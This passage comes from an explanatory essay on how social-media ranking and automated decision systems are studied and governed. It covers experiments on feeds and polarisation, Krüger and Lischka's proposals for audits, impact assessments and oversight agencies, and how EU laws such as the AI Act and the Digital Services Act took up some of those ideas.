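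The study also tested two older claims, that such rankings work against editors' choices and that they simply confirm people's opinions. News organisations supplied 27 percent of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11 percent in the ranked one, which fits the first claim. Conservative posts made up 5.4 percent of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3 percent in their ranked feeds, which does not fit the second. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation, or dislike of people who support the other party.

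Ranking can change how people feel about the opposing party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users in a ten-day experiment. When the extension moved hostile political posts down, participants' feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale. When it added more of these posts, feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that linked personalised ranking and rewards for engagement to more polarised audiences.

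The 2017 paper's claim should therefore be narrowed. Some rankings can increase polarisation, but X's 2023 ranking did not measurably do so compared with a chronological feed. The link between anger and reach is also less consistent than the paper implied, since Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts received no more engagement than moderate ones.

### Remedies and a test of other rankings

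Lischka and Stöcker wanted users to have a choice of rankings. One might show only news sources that follow published editorial principles, and another the posts that friends had recommended most often over the past 48 hours. They thought returning to chronological feeds was impractical because there are too many posts. Platforms could also slow people down, as the Norwegian broadcaster's site NRKbeta was doing by testing a three-question quiz that readers had to pass before commenting on certain articles. For the industry as a whole, they suggested a code of professional ethics and an "Algorithm Council" modelled on the German Press Council.

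Platforms restricted access to their data, and Facebook forbade the invented profiles with which outsiders could have tested its ranking. In their review, Lischka and Stöcker called for researchers to have access to the data and for independent audits, but not for publication of the code. They also suggested studying rankings from outside through panels of volunteers, similar to the households used to measure television ratings. Browser extensions later made such panels practical without the platforms' help, and the EU's Digital Services Act then gave researchers a legal route to some of the platforms' data.

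In the largest such study, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether other measures of relevance would do better. They randomly assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. One alternative promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added articles from 95 credible news sources of different political leanings.

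Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees out of 100. The two alternatives just described had the clearest effects, each a little over 0.04 standard deviations. Users spent about 20 seconds less per day on Facebook and 20 seconds more on X, so a platform can change its ranking without losing much of its users' time. But users reported slightly worse experiences, and even the ranking that added news did not measurably improve their knowledge of the news.

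The extension worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media on their phones. It also changed only volunteers' feeds. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for all users, because politicians and journalists would then adapt what they post, but an experiment with scattered volunteers cannot test that.

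## Proposals for governing algorithms, and what became law

Lischka's third policy paper, *Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen* (Krüger and Lischka 2018), collects proposed remedies from lawyers, computer scientists, public bodies and campaigners, and sorts them by the problem they address. It does not test them. Each proposal has a short profile that lists who would enforce it and how far it has been developed. Of the 20 proposals, 17 were still ideas, some with an early prototype or a model in another field.

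Their starting point is that people set the goals of software. In the paper's foreword, Lischka and Müller-Eiselt objected to the common complaint that algorithms rule over us, because it obscures who is responsible. For example, when a city commissions software to allocate its existing school places, someone has already decided not to ask how to create more good ones. Krüger and Lischka argued that people are also responsible for software that learns from data. Such software finds patterns automatically, but people decide what counts as success, choose the data and act on the result. They concluded that an operator who cannot explain a decision should not blame the machine's supposed autonomy.

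In the preface to his case studies with Klingel, Lischka and Müller-Eiselt had written that the programs they wanted Germans to discuss already influenced court rulings and loans, and were much simpler than the AI of science fiction. People associate AI with characters like HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001* that has intentions and consciousness, but they wrote that strong AI of this kind existed only in literature and film.

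The 2018 paper defines strong AI as a system that would solve problems other than those it was given, define its own optimisation goals and choose its own training data. Krüger and Lischka called this fiction and the aim of a few research projects, and thought worrying about it was not justified at the time. Their definition is easier to apply than the earlier one because it depends on what a system does, and there is no agreed test for consciousness.

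### Four questions about school places

Krüger and Lischka's *Was zu tun ist, damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen*, a shorter version of the paper, presents the four fields of action as questions. Both versions use New York City's system for assigning pupils to high schools as an example. Pupils rank the schools they want, and schools can also state preferences. In its first year the system cut the number of pupils without a place from 31,000 to 3,000. The city's Independent Budget Office praised it for meeting many more pupils' wishes, but doubted that this was the best goal. Pupils with below-average grades mostly went to schools with below-average ratings, and these pupils and schools were concentrated in poorer districts.

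| Question | New York's school places |
|---|---|
| Is the goal socially appropriate? | People disagree. The city could try to meet families' wishes, or to make pupils' chances independent of their background. |
| Does the system achieve its goal? | Largely, if the goal is to meet families' wishes. |
| Are systems and operators diverse enough? | There is one system and one operator, so families cannot avoid it. |
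| Do law, state expertise and individual skills suffice? | Probably not. In late 2017 the city council voted for a task force on the city's algorithms, having struggled to get answers itself. |

An invented example shows why technical quality cannot settle the first question. Schools A and B have two places each. Anna and Ben live near A, the better-rated school, and Carla and David live near B. Anna, Ben and Carla want A, and David wants B. If A prefers applicants who live nearby, it takes Anna and Ben, and three of the four pupils get their first choice. If A draws lots instead, Carla has a two-in-three chance of a place, and three pupils still get their first choice. Software that only counts fulfilled wishes would rate both rules as equally good, although the first always keeps Carla out of the better-rated school.

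The third question suits this case less well. Krüger and Lischka valued variety for its own sake, but a single system is better than competing ones at preventing one pupil from holding several offers while another has none.

In the blog post that introduced the paper on reframe[Tech], Krüger and Lischka highlighted four instruments: impact assessments, seals for data quality, a right for the federal anti-discrimination agency to sue, and an expert agency for algorithms. European law now contains provisions similar to several of these, but that does not show that the paper influenced lawmakers. Krüger and Lischka had taken most of their proposals from other people, whose work lawmakers could also read.

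### Impact assessments and explanations

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman modelled impact assessments for algorithms on the environmental assessments that precede building projects. Before using the software, an operator would have to describe the system's goals, the quality of its data and the expected results, and an independent body would then review the assessment. Krüger and Lischka wanted the document to include expected error rates and side effects as well. Once the system was running, outsiders could compare its results with the forecast.

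Software that assigns patients to hospital beds could be designed to fill the most beds, bill insurers for the most treatment or provide the best care. In an assessment, the operator would have to state which of these goals the hospital had chosen and whose interests it served. The weakness is that the operator could give a one-sided account. Krüger and Lischka asked how to prevent this but left the question open.

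The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes up part of this idea. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and assigning people to schools. Public bodies and some companies must assess how such a system would affect fundamental rights before they first use it. Public bodies must also enter a summary in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. But for most of these uses the provider checks its own compliance, so the Act has no general equivalent of Shneiderman's independent review.

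The act might not cover New York's system if the city were in Europe. Its definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and matching pupils to schools requires nothing more. Krüger and Lischka deliberately included such software because a fixed rule can exclude people just as effectively as a learned one.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and school admissions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review.

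The GDPR already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, and it entitles those affected to meaningful information about the logic involved. Krüger and Lischka pointed out that most systems fall outside these rules because they only advise a human. In Polish job centres, for example, software sorted unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Staff rarely overruled it, partly because justifying their decision would have taken time.

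The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to grant or refuse a loan. The rule now applies even if a bank employee merely signs off on the result. The AI Act goes further for most high-risk uses, giving people a right to an explanation even when the software's output was only advice to the person who decided.

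Krüger and Lischka were interested in *counterfactual explanations*, which researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had proposed. Such an explanation describes the smallest change that would have led to a different result. A woman refused a loan might learn that she would have got it with an income of 31,000 euros instead of 28,000. She would know what to aim for, and the bank would not have to publish its formula. But she would not learn whether the bank's data were wrong or left out people like her. The Court of Justice indicated in February 2025 that an explanation of this kind may be enough under the GDPR, so this objection now applies to the law as well.

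### Audits, data labels and lawsuits

A system with a sensible goal can still fail to achieve it, or do too much harm in achieving it. Krüger and Lischka illustrated this with the face recognition trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station, which about 160,000 people pass through every day. If the software wrongly flagged one percent of them, the police would have to stop some 1,600 innocent people a day. If 20 wanted people also passed through and the software recognised 16 of them, only about one alarm in a hundred would be correct. Stricter software would raise fewer false alarms but miss more wanted people.

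Outsiders often cannot inspect a system, but they can compare its inputs with its outputs. Before the German election of 2017, AlgorithmWatch asked volunteers to install a browser extension that sent in their Google results for 16 politicians and parties. With up to 600 volunteers contributing a day, it found little sign of strong personalisation, though results varied somewhat by region. The volunteers were not representative, and Krüger and Lischka concluded that the law should require operators in certain fields to give researchers access.

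The Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the risks they pose to society, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to internal data. They must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, a modest version of the choice of rankings that Lischka and Stöcker wanted. The act does not open up the software used by employers, banks or school authorities to outside scrutiny.

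Access to a program's code does not help unless someone has the time to examine it. The code of OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic, was public, yet a serious flaw called Heartbleed went unreported for years. Essentially one full-time employee had been maintaining the program. Krüger and Lischka therefore called for funding for independent watchdogs, and disclosed that the Bertelsmann Stiftung already supported AlgorithmWatch.

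Audits should cover the data too, since even correct data can mislead. In an example from the paper, a company studies the careers of staff it hired between the 1970s and the 1990s. Most of those who succeeded are men who did military service, and none has a certificate in Scrum, a newer method of managing projects. Software trained on these records might favour former soldiers and ignore the certificate. A seal or label would describe where the data came from, whom they represent and which uses they are unsuitable for, much as food producers can trace an egg to a farm. Researchers had already tried such "datasheets" on a few datasets.

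The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to record where their data comes from and to check it for gaps and bias. This information goes mainly into files for the authorities. The law has adopted the record-keeping but not the public label, so a job applicant will not find a seal on the test.

The proposal on lawsuits addresses the difficulty individuals have in recognizing a pattern of discrimination. An applicant whom a test rejects because of her age has no way of knowing that it also rejected hundreds of others her age. In 2016 an expert panel reviewing Germany's General Equal Treatment Act suggested giving the federal anti-discrimination agency two new powers. The agency could ask a court to declare a practice unlawful without naming a victim, and people who sued later could use the ruling as evidence. It could also bring a case with the consent of those affected, again to establish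 that the practice was unlawful and not to win them damages.

Such a case may come too late because learning software changes. The paper quotes the legal scholar Mario Martini, who compared such software to a chameleon and said that a judgment that takes two years may concern a version nobody uses any more. The agency would therefore need records of how the software worked at the time of its decision.

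As of 2025, German law still did not give the agency a right to sue. Two EU directives required member states to give their equality bodies a role in court by June 2026, but a state can comply without letting them sue in their own name. Consumer associations, by contrast, have been able to sue businesses in Germany for redress on behalf of groups of consumers since October 2023, though they cannot sue public authorities this way.

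### Variety and state expertise

Krüger and Lischka wanted a variety of systems, partly so that one job test would not bar a person everywhere. New developers need data, however, and they use ImageNet, a collection of 3.2 million labelled photographs that researchers published in 2009, to show what open data can achieve. Between 2010 and 2017 the best software in the annual ImageNet competition improved its recognition rate from 71.8 to 97.3 percent, helped by better hardware.

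Open data cannot solve the problem everywhere. Facebook and Google had the best face recognition because they could train it on millions of their users' pictures, which they could not publish without violating those users' privacy. They also had exclusive records of what people clicked on. Since March 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines on fair terms. But the law has done the least to ensure variety, because neither the GDPR nor the AI Act stops employers from all buying the same test.

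The state could also use its power as a customer. German authorities sometimes include social and environmental standards in their tenders, and Krüger and Lischka suggested adding auditability, impact assessments and open standards for software. An authority could do this without waiting for a new regulator. The effect would depend on whether its staff could judge the bids, and Krüger and Lischka found that staff often lacked the knowledge to do so.

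One proposal was an expert agency that would follow technical developments, classify algorithmic systems by risk, set standards and identify systems that need an audit or a ban. Most of the authors Krüger and Lischka cited wanted the agency only to advise, but the American lawyer Andrew Tutt wanted it to approve dangerous algorithms before they reached the market, as regulators do with medicines. Others preferred to strengthen existing regulators because judging software that recommends drugs, for example, requires knowledge of drugs. Krüger and Lischka supported both central and specialist expertise, but first wanted a survey of which sectors used algorithmic systems and which authorities already supervised them.

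The EU split supervision between an AI Office at the European Commission, which oversees general-purpose models, and national authorities, which oversee most other uses of AI. The German government chose the Federal Network Agency, which already regulated telecommunications, for the central role, and the financial regulator BaFin for banks and insurers. Krüger and Lischka had warned that companies offer experts better pay and prospects than the state does, and a new legal mandate does not change that.

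The paper gives less attention to individual skills. One example is Justice.exe, a program by students at the University of Utah. The user plays a judge and gives 50 fictional defendants either the minimum or the maximum sentence. The program then shows which characteristics it has learned to associate with harsh sentences, such as earlier convictions or skin colour. Users quickly learn how software picks up human prejudice, but knowing this does not help a rejected applicant who has nowhere to complain. The paper accepts this point and insists that institutions must share the burden.

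### Ethics codes and enforcement

The paper also recommends codes of professional ethics for the people who build these systems. Critics object that such codes change little if nobody enforces them. In early 2020 Thiel published preliminary results of a search she had done for AlgorithmWatch in *Viel Lärm um Wenig* ("Much Ado about Little"). By October 2019 she had found 109 ethical guidelines from 95 companies, associations, governments and other bodies. She judged that 32 should have had some means of enforcement, because their authors had committed themselves and could act on that commitment. Only three had a clear mechanism. Another four mentioned some form of oversight but left its powers unclear.

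Thiel's example was Apple, which belonged to the Partnership on AI, an association whose members promise to protect privacy. Apple employees still listened to recordings of users' requests to its voice assistant Siri, and by her account the company stopped only when threatened with a class action. She blamed the pressure for profit and rejected the excuse that ethics was new to the software industry, since companies had been discussing their social responsibility for decades. Her count covers only what organisations publish, so some may have internal procedures that she could not find, but outsiders have little reason to trust a promise they cannot check. The count also does not measure how companies without guidelines behave.

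Krüger and Lischka had anticipated the objection in 2018, when they wrote that the existing guidelines were general and non-binding, and that nobody had yet used them to judge a disputed case. They proposed copying the institutions of older professions, such as hospital ethics committees, which discuss individual cases, and the German Press Council, which rules on complaints and updates its code. They also preferred codes about procedure, which would oblige developers to explain decisions, document errors and allow outside tests. Compliance with such requirements is easier to check than compliance with a general commitment to serve humanity.

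This answers only half of the objection. Data scientists do not need a licence to practise, so they cannot lose it as doctors can. Krüger and Lischka acknowledged that the field had no common training or professional body, and that the proposals they had found did not explain how to make a code binding. The Press Council is not an encouraging model either, because its most severe penalty is a public reprimand. Such a code needs the backing of a law, or at least of customers who will refuse to buy from those who break it. Yet Krüger and Lischka, who ended their paper's last chapter with the call to "act now", also advised testing the existing proposals before rushing to regulate.

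### General-purpose models

Krüger and Lischka borrowed an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1998 compared the progress of computers to water rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands and social skills on the peaks. By 2018, they wrote, the water had risen over the board game Go. The programs they wrote about each solved one problem, whereas in 2026 a single model can write software, summarise a medical file and rank job applicants.

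Such models make the paper's distinction between weak and strong AI less clear. They solve problems that their developers never specified. When they work as agents, they set intermediate goals, although people still assign the task. They can also produce and select training data for later models, within a process that people design. The 2017 definition requires consciousness for strong AI, so one could still call these models weak. The 2018 definition no longer clearly settles whether they are weak or strong, and the 2018 reassurance about strong AI depended on that distinction being clear.

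The premise that people set the goals has therefore become less accurate as a description, since developers can only partly predict how a model will behave after training. It is still a workable rule for assigning responsibility. Suppose a school authority asks a chatbot to rank applicants without saying how to weigh grades against distance. The model will weigh them in a way that neither the developer nor the authority chose. But the authority chose to use the chatbot and could have stated the criteria.

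Assessing the chatbot alone would reveal little about its effect on school admissions. The paper's concept of the ADM process is still useful because it includes the setting in which people use the software. The AI Act also takes use into account. Under its postponed rules, anyone who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can take on the duties of its provider. Since August 2025, separate rules have required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks and reduce them.

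Checking results has become harder, because a model that ranks applicants well may still be bad at detecting fraud, and its developer may replace it at any time. An authority would have to repeat its tests for each use and after each update. Variety is also harder to judge, because ten companies may sell hiring tools that all run on the same model. An error in that model could lead all ten tools to reject the same applicant. Regulators who want to protect variety will have to count the underlying models as well as the products.

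The framework is least useful when the harm does not come from a decision about a person, as when a model helps someone break into a computer network, because participation is a poor measure of that danger. Krüger and Lischka discussed security, including manipulated training data and software whose parts come from several countries, but wrote that the subject raised more questions than there were answers. They proposed legal protection for researchers who look for flaws, and otherwise called for further study.
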